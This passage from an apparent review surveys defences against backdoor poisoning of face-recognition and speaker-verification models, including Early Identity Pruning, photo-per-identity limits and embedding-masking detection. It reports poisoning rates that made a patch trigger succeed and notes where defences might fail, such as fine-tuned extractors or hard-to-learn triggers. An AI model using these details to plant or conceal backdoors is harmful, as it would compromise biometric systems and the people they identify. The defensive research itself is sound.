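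Unnervik's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, also proposes comparing a suspect model's weights with those of clean models. This avoids a search over classes but requires a set of clean models.

### Learning speed and masking

Le Roux and colleagues propose Early Identity Pruning, a defence for whoever trains the extractor. They noticed that a network trained from scratch learns to recognise the poisoned identity sooner than it learns ordinary identities. Their method therefore removes the best-recognised identity from the training data every 500 batches until it has removed ten. Across five network designs, attack success had fallen to zero by batch 3,000, and the finished extractors recognised faces about as well as normal extractors.

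Of these defences, this one comes closest to testing whether triggers and identity features differ, because it depends on the trigger being easier to learn than anybody's face. Nine of the ten identities it removed were clean, which matters little among thousands. But the method might not work when an attacker fine-tunes a finished extractor, because the network already recognises the ordinary people well. It might also miss a trigger that is hard to learn, such as the small square that works on only one person.

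They also recommend limiting the number of photographs per person. A patch backdoor worked at least 99% of the time when 0.05% of the training images contained the trigger, but at most 4.2% of the time when 0.01% did. A limit could keep the number of poisoned images for any one identity below what the backdoor needs, whatever the trigger looks like.

*BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes a check on live images for general-purpose image encoders, which, like face recognition models, produce embeddings instead of class names. The check covers more and more of the image and tracks how the embedding changes. With a trigger present, the embedding hardly changes at first, then jumps once enough of the trigger is covered. The method doesn't need a list of classes, but faces could be a difficult case because covering the eyes might also cause a jump. If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, the same patches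 would cover both the trigger and the eyes.

Results from voice recognition are somewhat encouraging. *STEP* (2026) reports an AUC of 99.8% for a backdoor detector on an open-set speaker-verification system. The trigger was a constant tone, which is probably easier to separate from a voice than sunglasses are from a face. Another detector, SCALE-UP, did little better than chance in the closed-set audio tests but scored above 98% in the open-set one. *STEP* attributes that difference to whether the software rescaled each recording, not to the change from closed-set to open-set recognition.
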